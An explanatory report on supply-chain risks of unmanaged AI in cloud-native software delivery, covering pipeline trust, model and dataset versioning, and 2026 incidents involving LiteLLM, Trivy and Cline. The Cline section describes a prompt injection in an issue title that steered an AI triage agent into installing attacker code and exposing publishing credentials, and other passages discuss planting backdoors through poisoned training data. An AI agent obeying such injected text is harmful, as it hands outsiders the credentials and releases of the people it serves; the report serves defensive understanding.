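# Supply-chain risks of unmanaged AI in cloud-native software delivery

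## How cloud-native delivery works and where AI enters it

Cloud-native software delivery is the practice of building applications as containers and releasing them through automated pipelines to a platform that runs them. A container is a running program that the operating system walls off from the other programs on the same machine. A pipeline (often written CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery) is the series of automated steps that build, test, package and deploy the software after each change to its code. The platform at the end is usually Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts containers across a group of machines and replaces them when a new version arrives. CNCF (2026), the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts the Kubernetes project, found in its annual survey that 82% of container users ran Kubernetes in production, up from 66% in 2023. (The foundation's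 stated mission is to make this way of working "ubiquitous", and 98% of the organizations in the survey had already taken it up, so the figures mostly describe the converted.)

Companies that deliver software this way now ship models, datasets and AI libraries inside their products, and they also let AI tools write code, choose packages and act inside the pipeline. In a CNCF survey, 66% of organizations that host generative models said they use Kubernetes to run some or all of them, though 44% of respondents ran no AI workloads on Kubernetes yet. Unmanaged AI is any of this AI that a company uses without a record, a named owner or an enforced check. Outsiders' code, data or text could pass through these gaps into production. How that could happen depends on what a pipeline already trusts before it contains any AI.

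### From commit to running container

A hypothetical team has a product that reads customers' support tickets and sends each one to the right department. A developer has fixed a bug in how the program handles attachments and wants the fix in production by the afternoon. *Strategies for the Integration of Software Supply Chain Security in DevSecOps CI/CD*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Chandramouli, Kautz and Torres-Arias (2024), divides the path from source code to production into build, test, package and deploy stages.

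The fix starts in the source repository, which keeps every version of the team's code. The developer saves the change there as a commit and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the commit into the main version, which a colleague reads and approves. The repository accepts the commit because it comes from an account with write access. A credential is any password, key or token that proves a right to do something, and the ones used at this stage are the developer's own, stored on a laptop. Chandramouli and colleagues advise companies to treat write access as a high risk, to require review by a second developer and to keep laptops out of the build, since an attacker may already have compromised the laptops.

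Outsiders can reach this step too. On a public project, anyone can copy the repository (the copy is called a fork) and open a pull request from it, and the pipeline commonly tests the proposed code before a person has looked at it. Because running unreviewed code could expose the pipeline's credentials, GitHub Actions, the pipeline service of the code host GitHub, runs pull requests from forks of public repositories with a read-only token and no access to secrets (GitHub, 2021). However, this protection depends on which event starts the workflow. Another event makes the repository's secrets and write permissions available, and GitHub's security roadmap for the service (GitHub, 2026) describes attacks that exploit such subtle differences between triggers.

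Once the colleague has merged the fix, the release pipeline starts on a runner, a machine that carries out pipeline jobs. A workflow file lists the steps, and many of them are "actions", ready-made scripts that other people publish for reuse. The team trusts the runner, each action and whoever maintains it, and, less obviously, the tools that came installed on the runner. Ten practitioners from eight companies discussed this at a closed meeting in September 2025. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports that they could not always tell how often GitHub updates its runner machines or which tool versions these contain. GitHub does publish an inventory of the software on them, so a team can look up some of this information.

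The job at this step receives an automatic token for the repository and often holds cloud keys and registry passwords as well. GitHub warns in its documentation that an action can read the automatic token even when the workflow doesn't pass it along. It adds in its security guidance that a single compromised action would have access to all of the repository's secrets and might be able to write to the code. As of March 2026, GitHub's own runners did not restrict outbound network traffic, so a script that found a secret could send it anywhere. Careful teams limit the token to the permissions the job needs and replace stored cloud keys with short-lived ones.

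Workflows often refer to actions by a tag, a label such as a version number. The maintainer, or an attacker who has stolen the maintainer's password, can move the tag to different code, and the next run will fetch the new code. Pinning, or naming a dependency by an exact version or content hash, prevents this. But GitHub acknowledges that pinning is hard to manage at scale, and an action may call other actions that the team's pin does not cover.

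The build downloads packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where anyone can fetch published software. The packages a program needs are its dependencies, and the packages those need in turn are transitive dependencies, which nobody on the team chose. SLSA, a framework for supply-chain security, sorts threats into nine kinds by where in the process they occur, and under this framework every dependency has its own nine, as does every dependency of that dependency. According to Chandramouli and colleagues, people tend to choose open-source packages by the reputation of the developer or repository, and nothing guarantees that a package matches the source code its author wrote. Fetching a public package requires no credentials, but a package can run its own code while it installs, which puts any credentials already on the runner at risk.

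Next the pipeline packs the program, its dependencies and anything else it needs to run into a container image, and uploads it to an image registry. Most teams start from a base image that someone else maintains, so they also have to trust its maintainer. Uploading requires a credential with write access to the registry, and anyone who steals that credential can publish a different program under the team's name.

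Finally, Kubernetes downloads the image and starts it. The cluster (the group of machines Kubernetes controls) holds credentials for private registries, and the running program holds its own, such as a database password. The Kubernetes documentation page *Images* describes two ways to name an image version, by tag or by digest. A tag can be moved to different contents, as with actions, whereas a digest is a hash of the contents and never changes. If a deployment file gives neither, Kubernetes uses the tag "latest", and if it gives no registry, Kubernetes uses Docker's public one. A team that deploys by tag trusts everyone who can write to the registry, and if someone moves the tag, old and new code may run side by side. To restrict what runs, a team can add admission control, a platform check that rejects anything that violates a stated policy.

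Some companies use GitOps, in which a tool in the cluster watches the repository and applies whatever configuration it finds there. The pipeline then needs no credentials for the cluster, but anyone who can merge a change can also deploy it.

A supply-chain attack exploits these relationships of trust. The attacker compromises something the victim already trusts, such as a package, an action or a maintainer's account, and the victim's own pipeline then fetches and deploys the result. Chandramouli and colleagues divide the process into compromise, propagation and exploitation, and they attribute its success to people's implicit trust in legitimate channels such as software updates. They cite the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, in which the attackers found a single point of compromise that delivered software to several government agencies. Such attacks are intentional, unlike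 defects such as the Log4Shell flaw, a mistake that exposed a large number of systems through one widely used component.

### A component in the product, a worker in the pipeline

Now suppose the team's program sorts customer tickets with a classifier built on a model from Hugging Face, a public registry for AI models and datasets. The team retrains the classifier every night on recent tickets. When the classifier cannot categorize a ticket, a software library sends the ticket to one of several outside language-model services. An AI agent, which is a language model that can take actions, reviews the team's pull requests.

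The model, the training set and the library are components of the product, while the agent runs in the pipeline and never reaches a customer. The practitioners at the September 2025 meeting made the same distinction, between what Rahman and colleagues call "the supply chain for AI" and the role of AI within the supply chain. The distinction is useful because outsiders get in differently in each case.

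The model is a file that a stranger uploaded, and it consists mainly of weights, the numbers learned in training. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, describe Hugging Face as the de facto distribution hub for models with public weights, so the team's choice is ordinary. Still, it puts the uploader in the same position as the author of a package. Security agencies from eight countries warn, in NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, that an attacker can add malicious code to a model file and that the code runs when someone loads it. If the program fetches the model when it starts up, the model never passes through the build or the image registry, so a scan of the container image will miss it.

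Every ticket a customer sends today may help train tomorrow's classifier, and anybody with an account can send one. Cesarano and Monperrus treat each data source as a dependency whose contents may change without any version event in the system that consumes it. They also describe the loop that the invented team has built, in which logs from a running system return to training. The nightly refresh can change, without a pull request, how the product sorts every ticket, whereas the earlier bug fix needed a colleague's approval before it could change how the product handles attachments.

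The library looks more familiar, since it comes from a package registry and has transitive dependencies like any other. But unlike most libraries, it holds the keys to several paid services, handles the text of customers' tickets, and connects the product to models that the team does not host and that their providers can change at will.

The agent runs as an agentic workflow, a pipeline workflow in which a language-model agent reads input and can take actions. Its input includes the title, description and code of a pull request, all of which a stranger can write on a public repository. Unlike a conventional test, which runs the same steps whatever the description contains, an agent chooses its next step partly based on what it reads. This makes prompt injection possible, where an AI system treats text from an outsider as instructions.

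GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests that come from forks, but the agent needs a key to reach its model service. A team that wants the agent to review outside contributions is therefore likely to give some job both the stranger's text and a key, which is the combination GitHub's rule exists to prevent. The potential harm depends on what else the job can do. If its token can only post comments, an attacker gains rather little beyond the key. If the token can merge code and the team practises GitOps, there are few steps between the stranger's text and production.

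Agents can also add to the supply chain in ways that dependency lists don't show. Some companies at the 2025 meeting block or tightly limit connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside tools and data. Rahman and colleagues write that tools that pull in code from internal repositories, or even from documents, "quietly expand the supply chain". Government guidance on AI agents from May 2026 lists expanded attack surfaces and reduced accountability among the main risks, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman.

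### What makes AI unmanaged

A piece of AI counts as managed if it meets three conditions: a record shows which version the company runs and where, a named person or team owns it and acts on reported problems, and an enforced check can stop it from running or limit what it does. A piece that fails any one of these is unmanaged.

Each test has a precedent in ordinary practice. According to the joint guidance, risk management requires full visibility of AI systems and their supply chains, and organizations should keep an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. NIST's model of the pipeline gives every artifact (any file that the pipeline consumes or produces) an owner, and the practitioners in 2025 discussed how to define ownership for workflows that agents drive. The third test requires enforcement, which a rule on an internal web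 page does not provide. According to SLSA, enforcement is needed because many organizations handle thousands of packages and cannot rely on every team to do the right thing unaided.

Applied to the invented team, the tests might come out as follows.

| Part | What comes from outside | Recorded? | Owned? | Check enforced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model from Hugging Face | Weights and files from an uploader | No: a script names the model without a version | No: the engineer who chose it has left | No |
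| Nightly training set | Text from customers | No: each refresh overwrites the last | Yes: the support department | No |
| Routing library | Code from a package registry | Yes: an exact version in the dependency file | Yes: the platform team | Yes: the pipeline rejects versions with known flaws |
| Review agent | Text and code in pull requests | Yes: a workflow file in the repository | No: nobody took it over after a trial | No: it has the default token and no limits |

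Only the library passes, because the team's existing rules for packages happened to cover it. Even a managed component like this can do damage, because an attacker could compromise its next release before anyone knows of a flaw to check for. The tests concern whether the company would notice a problem and could respond, so an unmanaged component may be harmless, as most models and datasets presumably are.

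Unmanaged AI is easy to confuse with shadow AI. IBM's *What is shadow AI?* distinguishes shadow AI from "shadow IT", the use of any software or hardware on a company's network without the IT department's approval, knowledge or oversight. A sponsored article in TechRadar (2026) uses "shadow AI" for AI tools, models and agents that people use without the business's approval or oversight, such as a developer's unapproved coding assistant. In this report, shadow AI is AI that people adopted without approval, regardless of oversight. It will usually be unmanaged too, since a company can hardly assign an owner to a tool it doesn't know about.

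An approved tool can still be unmanaged. The team's review agent may have gone through procurement, a legal review and a security questionnaire, and it would still fail two of the three tests. A survey that asks only about unapproved tools will miss it. Approval also covers a product only as it was on the day of the decision, and the parts of the ticket classifier keep changing after that, including its training set, which changes every night.

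## Structural analysis: why AI components escape the usual checks

The ticket classifier changes every night, and the usual software checks would detect very little of that change. Cesarano and Monperrus, researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argued in April 2026 that this problem is structural because reproducible builds, version numbers and signed records all depend on assumptions that AI components violate.

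They divide the software behind an AI system into four layers. The data acquisition layer collects and cleans training data, which for the hypothetical team means the nightly job that gathers customers' tickets. The training layer turns that data into weights. The inference layer runs the finished model along with its prompts, outside tools and filters, so it includes the routing library. The fourth layer is shared infrastructure, such as containers, pipelines and monitoring, which the other three use.

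Cesarano and Monperrus base their argument on the difference between readable files and trained ones. Container images, scripts and deployment files, which they call "symbolic" artifacts, contain explicit logic, and a person can work out what they do by inspecting them or regenerating them from source. In a trained artifact, such as a set of weights, the behavior comes from learned numbers, and inspection won't reveal it. A reviewer can read a one-line change to the ticket program, but if the nightly job changes ten million weights, the reviewer can list every changed number and still not know which tickets will go to the wrong department.

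### Verifiability

If the team pins its Hugging Face model by hash, it knows that every download is the file the uploader published, but not how the uploader made it. Attackers might have broken into the uploader's training machines and added examples that teach the model to mark any ticket containing a certain phrase as urgent. The hash would still match, and the uploader's signature would be valid because the model came from the legitimate system. The model would also sort all other tickets correctly.

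In principle, reproducible builds can expose this attack in ordinary software. An independent party can compile the same source in the same environment and get an identical file, so a mismatch reveals tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus write that model training is "inherently non-reproducible". Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and on a GPU that order varies. The differences grow over millions of training steps. Two untampered runs therefore produce different weights, so a mismatch doesn't show tampering.

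Later work in 2026 has made the word "inherently" out of date. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-weight language model with arithmetic that gives identical results on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and CPUs. They fixed the order of every sum and of the training data, and published the data, a hash for each step and a copy of the model from every hundredth step. An outsider can replay any single step on one consumer machine, and many outsiders could together check the whole run. Training took about five times as long as with well-optimized conventional software. Partly for that reason, they used about a tenth of the training text used for a comparable open model, and OPEN-1B trails on benchmarks.

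Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) have since reported a much lower overhead in *CertiSum*, though against a different baseline. For models with 8 to 14 billion weights, their method added 12% to 61% to the time of a training step at the larger input sizes they tried. It gave identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips in runs of 200 steps, but a full training run is far longer.

An auditor who replays a whole training run learns that the weights came from the published data and code. This does not remove biases from the model, as Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge, and it requires the publisher to release the data. They list Qwen and DeepSeek among the model families whose makers release the weights but are less open about what went into them.

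### Versioning

A package manager records which version of each component a program needs and refuses combinations that conflict. Cesarano and Monperrus note that no such tool covers the links between AI components. An adapter, for example, is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a larger base model, and it works properly only with the exact base it was trained on. Suppose the team's nightly job trains an adapter but doesn't change the base model. The team's script names the base without a version, so if the uploader publishes a new one, the program may fetch it at the next restart and combine it with an adapter made for the old one. If the two versions have the same dimensions, no error appears. That night's job might then fix the fault by training a new adapter, and nobody would learn why a day's tickets had been misrouted.

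An index can go stale in the same way. Suppose the routing library attaches similar past tickets whenever it sends a difficult one to an outside service. It would find them with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An index of past tickets is valid only for the embedding model that produced it. Google's *Embeddings*, the documentation for its embedding service, adds that a developer who embeds the documents as a classification task should embed the queries as one too. A program that mismatches the tasks will still run. Both text embedding models described there produce 3,072 numbers by default, so a team that switched from one to the other and kept its old index wouldn't even get a length error.

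In the best-known example, Chen, Zaharia and Zou prompted GPT-4 to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime (*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, 2023). The March 2023 version got 84% right and the June version 51%. Cesarano and Monperrus cite this as a case where customers had "no version selector" to return to the earlier version, but OpenAI offered both versions through its programming interface (API) at the time, which is how Chen and colleagues could compare them.

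Most of the drop in accuracy came from an instruction that had stopped working. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the March version gave, but the June version usually replied with only yes or no. When the researchers left that instruction out, accuracy was 60% in March and 51% in June. Half of the numbers were prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite, which yields about 50% accuracy regardless of the model's ability to identify primes. This is still a good example of the versioning gap, because the prompt had come to depend on one version of a model without anyone noticing. It also blurs the distinction between readable and trained files, since Cesarano and Monperrus count prompt templates as readable, yet nobody could have foreseen this change by reading the prompt.

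Customers can still select dated versions of some hosted models, and OpenAI lists GPT-4o versions from August and November 2024. But OpenAI also retires models, after notice periods that it says give customers time to test replacements and migrate. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model for longer. For everyone else, a pinned version works only until the provider stops running it, and the customer has no copy to run instead.

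### Observability

When two ordinary packages are incompatible, the program usually fails to compile or stops with an error that points to the problem, whereas AI systems tend to keep running. Suppose support staff close hundreds of billing complaints under "other" during a busy week. The nightly job learns from these tickets, and by Monday the classifier is sending most billing complaints to the general queue. Every ticket still quickly gets a valid department, so the team's dashboards, which track speed and error rates, look normal. By the time customers complain, someone has also edited the prompt for difficult tickets and the uploader has replaced the base model, so the team can't tell which change caused the problem.

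Cesarano and Monperrus propose labelling every answer with the versions of the model, prompt and index that produced it. A monitor would then check the answers for statistical shifts and compare any shift with the change log. They say mainstream software for running models does neither.

Errors in training can also go unnoticed. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, describes training runs that last for weeks, during which a bug or hardware glitch can corrupt the computation and be discovered only much later. Developers often compare summary measures with those of another run, but the measures are too noisy to show where the error began. Zhou and colleagues therefore align the runs bit by bit, which is another use for reproducible arithmetic.

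Ordinary software can also fail silently. An invoicing program can apply the wrong tax rate for months, but it makes the same error every time, so one test with a known answer will catch it. A ticket classifier misroutes some tickets even when it is working normally, so a single mistake is no evidence of a fault. The team can only spot a decline if it knows the classifier's previous error rate.

### Traceability

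The uploader of the team's base model may have started from one company's model, fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a university's dataset, and merged it with a second model by averaging their weights. The second model may have been distilled from a larger one, meaning it was trained to imitate the larger model's answers. If the university later finds poisoned examples in its dataset, it has no list of the models that were trained on them, and the ticket team has no way to discover that its classifier is one of them.

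In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 cases of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images. Developers had used it to train Stable Diffusion and many other image generators. The observatory recommended that they withdraw the affected models where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody could automate the withdrawals, because no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it.

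*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the same difficulty with flawed models. The flaws spread through fine-tuning and deployed applications without any declared dependency, and the researchers could trace them only by combining several unconnected data sources. Commercial boundaries add to the difficulty. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) observes that end-to-end auditing is harder when several organizations contribute to one product. Existing attempts to map these relationships rely heavily on manual curation or incomplete model descriptions, according to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026).

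A program has at least as many parents as it has dependencies, and the projects Cesarano and Monperrus measured declare about 97 on average. This weakens their claim that lineage is easy to follow in ordinary software partly because each derivation has a single parent. A team can keep track of 97 parents because a file in the repository lists them. The ticket team's problem is that nobody has written such a list for its model.

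### The size of the stack

To measure the scale of the AI software stack, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack. They listed the roles an AI system has to fill, such as a model registry or a tool that coordinates training, and had a language model propose open-source projects for each role, with references. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, documented its use in production, and made sure every role had at least one. The resulting 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies and pull in 11,508 transitive packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the transitive packages another 309 million, for a total of about 392 million.

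The count measures size, not vulnerability. A large, well-tested library may be safer than a short script that prints its keys to a log. Few companies would run all 48 projects, and a different selection would give a different total. The count is too low in one respect, because the researchers counted only direct dependencies for C and C++ components, and they left out links that exist only at runtime, such as those to GPU drivers.

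Shared infrastructure accounts for 51 million of the AI stack's 82.6 million lines of code (62%) and for most of its transitive dependencies. Much of the stack's code is therefore the kind of container and monitoring software that a company without AI might also run.

### An old problem, enlarged

That breakdown supports the view that AI only enlarges an old problem. In *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, Hepworth, Olive and colleagues (2024) describe how Google protects its own models and see "many of the same problems we've faced with traditional software", arriving faster. They think companies can adapt existing supply-chain tools "without reinventing the wheel". GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) points out that a service with no AI in it can already depend on thousands of transitive packages. The attackers who published a backdoored release of the AI library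 LiteLLM in early 2026 got in through a compromised dependency in its pipeline, and the same could have happened to any package.

Ordinary software often fails the verifiability test too. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, took 5,298 container image builds that had succeeded in 2023 and repeated them less than two years later. Only 72% still built, and none produced the original hash. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, built images from 1,123 public repositories twice in a row, and just 2.7% came out identical. With timestamps standardized, 78.7% still differed. Cesarano and Monperrus class container images as readable partly because people can regenerate them from source, but in practice people mostly can't regenerate the same image.

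Packages can be reproduced more often. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) covers 34,005 packages from four public registries. Depending on the registry, between 53% and 87% of the rebuilds that finished matched the published package. These figures count rebuilds with some harmless differences as matches and exclude packages that did not link to any public source code. The main obstacle was identifying the source version a package came from.

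Even before language models, hosted services changed while customers were relying on them. Practitioners who could not tell which tool versions GitHub's runners contained had much the same complaint as GPT-4's customers.

However, reproducibility failures in ordinary builds are easy to fix. Solarin made an example image reproducible with four small changes to its build file. *AROMA+* (2026) summarizes a study of six software ecosystems by Benedetti and colleagues, who found that nearly all packages could become reproducible with modest changes to configuration and tools. Reproducing a training run still takes considerably more resources, although fewer than it used to.

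The more lasting difference is what a reviewer can do after the check succeeds. If an ordinary build matches its source, the reviewer can read the source, which must contain any malicious code that went into the build. For OPEN-1B, a successful check of the training run leaves the reviewer with 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, and Donaghy and colleagues warn that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor. Existing tools help less with this part of the problem. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) finds that SLSA and Sigstore, a system for signing software, largely overlook where data came from and how models evolve.

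For the ticket team, the old-problem view is still the better place to start. Its model is unmanaged for reasons unrelated to its learned weights, and pinning it would have prevented the mismatched adapter. But pinning would only let the team identify the model exactly. The team still couldn't read the weights to learn how the model behaves, so it would have to test the model on tickets, and those tests are unlikely to include a phrase that only the attacker knows.

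## Incident reports: how AI tools and pipelines were compromised

In two of the best-documented attacks on AI tools in 2026, attackers obtained the credentials a project used to publish its software and released altered versions under the project's name. One project was LiteLLM, a library that gives programs a single way to call many companies' language models, much like the invented team's routing library. The other was Cline, an AI coding tool. The attackers reached LiteLLM's credentials through a security scanner that had no AI in it, and probably reached Cline's through an AI agent that took instructions from strangers. None of the best-documented attacks that year involved changing a model's weights.

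### A security scanner in LiteLLM's pipeline

Trivy is an open-source program from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws, and many teams run it on every build. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw stole a privileged token from the Trivy project in late February. The project had misconfigured a workflow that used a GitHub trigger that gives outsiders' pull requests access to secrets. SANS, a security training organization, traces the earlier SpotBugs and Nx breaches to the same trigger.

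Aqua Security replaced its credentials on March 1, but not all at once, so the thief may have seen some of the new ones. Microsoft (2026) also attributes the attack that followed to access left over from an incident that Aqua had not fully cleaned up. On March 19, a criminal group called TeamPCP used that access to point 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub action to malicious code, and also published a malicious version of the scanner. Pipelines that referred to the action by one of those tags ran the malicious code at their next scan. The code copied any credentials it could find on the runner and sent them to the attackers, so teams that scanned more often were more exposed.

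LiteLLM's pipeline also ran the malicious scanner. In *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name three contributing causes. The pipeline installed Trivy without pinning a version. All its steps shared one environment, so the scan could read secrets that only the release step needed. Those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and the image registries, and these credentials still worked after the job ended.

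On March 24, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers published version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM on PyPI, and 13 minutes later they published version 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) suggests that they bypassed the pipeline and uploaded the files directly, while another account that SOCRadar cites says the poisoned build published them. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that Callum McMahon, the researcher who found the malware, noticed at the time that the two versions had no matching release in the project's GitHub repository, which fits better with a direct upload. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, points out that anyone who audited only the source code would have seen nothing wrong.

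In LiteLLM 1.82.7, the malware started when a program loaded the gateway component. In 1.82.8, it started whenever Python did, even if nothing on the machine used LiteLLM. It collected cloud keys, database passwords, SSH keys and AI provider keys. Inside a Kubernetes cluster, it also read secrets from the whole cluster and tried to start a privileged container on each machine. Teams that had not chosen LiteLLM could also be infected, because several AI agent frameworks install it as a transitive dependency.

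The attack did not affect users of LiteLLM's official container image, whose build pins its dependencies. The hypothetical team would also have been unaffected, because its dependency file pins the routing library to an exact version. Its pipeline check for known flaws would not have helped that morning.

### Forty minutes and 2,500 organizations

LiteLLM says the malicious packages were on PyPI for about 40 minutes, and much of the later coverage repeats that figure. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when the registry blocks downloads. It also says the first user reported the malware 1 hour and 19 minutes after upload, more than half an hour after the packages were gone by LiteLLM's account.

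The download count also supports PyPI's exposure estimate of two and a half hours over LiteLLM's 40 minutes. PyPI recorded over 119,000 downloads of the bad versions and puts LiteLLM's usual traffic at about 1,700 installs a minute. At that rate, 40 minutes would produce 68,000 downloads, even if nobody had pinned a version. Over two and a half hours, 119,000 downloads would mean that 40% to 50% of installs were unpinned, which matches PyPI's estimate. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts the exposure at about three hours.

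The discrepancy affects the user-contributed scripts on LiteLLM's page, which search a company's pipeline jobs for the bad versions. By default they cover jobs only up to 12:44 UTC, but by PyPI's figures the packages were available until about 13:11. A company that ran a script unchanged could have missed installs from the last half hour and concluded that it was safe.

eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reports that Google identified an even longer installation window, of more than six hours, while investigating the effect on its Agent Development Kit. Google's window is probably longer because it covers the installs a user should treat as suspect. LiteLLM advises users to suspect anything installed up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload. Some margin is sensible because a build cache can keep supplying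 a package after the registry has blocked it.

In August 2026 several security companies published estimates of the damage based on the stolen data. CloudSEK (2026) reported that more than 2,500 organizations "may have been potentially affected". GitGuardian (2026) summarizes Hudson Rock's analysis of a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen files. *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations* (Kurmi, 2026) analyzes CloudSEK's list, and SOCRadar reviewed 2,188 records one by one.

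| Who counted | Organizations | What else they counted |
|---|---|---|
| CloudSEK | More than 2,500 | About 434,000 pipelines |
| Hudson Rock, as summarized by GitGuardian | 2,488 corporate domains | 433,909 files, including 118,829 runner dumps traced to those domains |
| Kurmi | 2,186 | 78,330 distinct secrets |
| SOCRadar | 2,188 | 2,085 organizations first seen before March 24 |

These four reports almost certainly describe the same stolen material, so they don't independently confirm one another. Their counts of affected organizations differ (about 2,190 versus about 2,500) depending on which files an analyst is willing to assign to a company. CloudSEK's figure of 434,000 pipelines also appears to match Hudson Rock's count of 433,909 files, though files and pipelines are different units. Hudson Rock found 17 dumps from the pipelines of a single organization.

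The larger problem is the name on the estimates. SOCRadar's earliest record dates from March 19, 18 minutes after the attackers built the malicious Trivy. Of the 2,188 organizations, 95% appear in the data before the bad LiteLLM versions existed. That leaves 103 that first appear on March 24, and some of those may also have lost their secrets through Trivy. GitGuardian's summary, which ties all 2,488 organizations to "one 40-minute window", therefore can't be right for most of them. The headlines described an AI supply-chain breach, but the figure in them mostly measures what happened to users of a conventional security scanner. (Organizations that appear early could have lost more secrets through LiteLLM later, so 103 isn't a count of LiteLLM's victims either.)

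The estimates also measure exposure, not harm. A match means a captured file seems to come from an organization's systems, and SOCRadar has high confidence in 56% of its matches. Matching can name the wrong organization or miss a victim. In one case, the email address in a file pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the machine belonged to its subsidiary AdsWizz. Many other dumps contain working passwords but no clue to the owner, so those victims are missing from every list. Estimates of the volume of data differ even more. eSecurity Planet cites a report of 195 terabytes, hundreds of times the unpacked size of Hudson Rock's archive.

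Far fewer cases of harm have been confirmed. The European Union's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, concluded with high confidence that the attackers used the Trivy stage to break into a European Commission cloud account, from which they took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. SOCRadar also reports that the security company Sophos confirmed at least one ransomware attack with credentials from the campaign. The FBI warned in July that more would follow, since a stolen credential works until someone replaces it.

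### The agent that read Cline's issues

Cline is an open-source coding assistant, and its maker says it has more than five million installs. On December 21, 2025, its developers added an agentic workflow to sort issues, the bug reports and requests people post on its GitHub page. For each new issue, the workflow started Anthropic's language model Claude and included the issue's title in its instructions. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run shell commands.

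*Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, describes how a stranger could reach Cline's releases by opening an issue. The issue's title would contain a prompt injection telling the agent to install a package from the attacker's copy of the repository, and installing it would run the attacker's code on the runner. Khan tested this in a private reconstruction of the workflow, and the agent complied every time.

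At that point the attacker would still have had little power, because the workflow's token could read the code and write on issues but could not change the repository. A careful team would apply roughly the same restriction. But the attacker could get around it through the build cache, a store of downloaded files that GitHub's workflows share to save time. The attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub discarded the legitimate entries, then put altered files in their place. The workflow that published Cline's nightly test version would later load those files, and it held the publishing credentials for npm and two stores of editor extensions. Those credentials also worked for ordinary releases. Restricting the token did not contain the agent, because the agent could run commands and shared a cache with a more privileged job.

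Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026, wrote again several times, got no useful reply and published on February 9. Rizwan (2026) says in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, that the team removed the workflows within 30 minutes and started replacing credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token. The exposed token stayed active, but npm's management page showed no active tokens, so the team believed it had finished.

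On February 17 someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed available for about eight hours. The only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline's editor extensions were not affected, and the main program file was identical to the previous release.

The flaw's role in the release is less certain than most summaries suggest. Khan's tests show that the agent could be steered, and Cline confirms that the flaw had put the token at risk. There are also signs that someone had tampered with the cache. Between January 31 and February 3, the nightly workflow failed in a way that matches a public cache-attack tool that Khan had written. On February 10, an anonymous sender told Khan that they had working npm credentials for Cline.

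Nobody has published logs showing that the attacker came in through the agent. Khan calls the agent the most obvious path but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it, and Rizwan describes only what an attacker "could" do. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says there is no public confirmation of how the token was stolen, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) uses the word "reportedly". *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* goes further, with a reconstruction in which a bug hunter found Khan's test in public before Khan had published anything, and used it.

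The dates support at least part of that reconstruction. The strange failures in the nightly workflow came a week before Khan's public disclosure, so publication probably did not tip off the attacker, even though the release came eight days after it. Someone probably stole the token around the start of February and used it after Cline had failed to revoke it. If so, the five weeks of silence after Khan's private report did more damage than the disclosure.

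### LiteLLM again, in October

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, releases went through a private repository, the company signed its container images, and only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. On October 21, the new pipeline still "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026).

No known evidence links the two attacks. According to GitGuardian's summary of the company's investigation, someone accidentally committed an administrative key for an internal LiteLLM service to a public repository on May 27. The team deleted the file about three hours later but did not revoke the key. On October 10 an attacker used it to enter the service and obtained an organization owner's GitHub token. The attacker then stole tokens from two other maintainers, overrode the protections on the code, built a release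 from a repository whose name resembled the real one, and approved it with a second maintainer's token.

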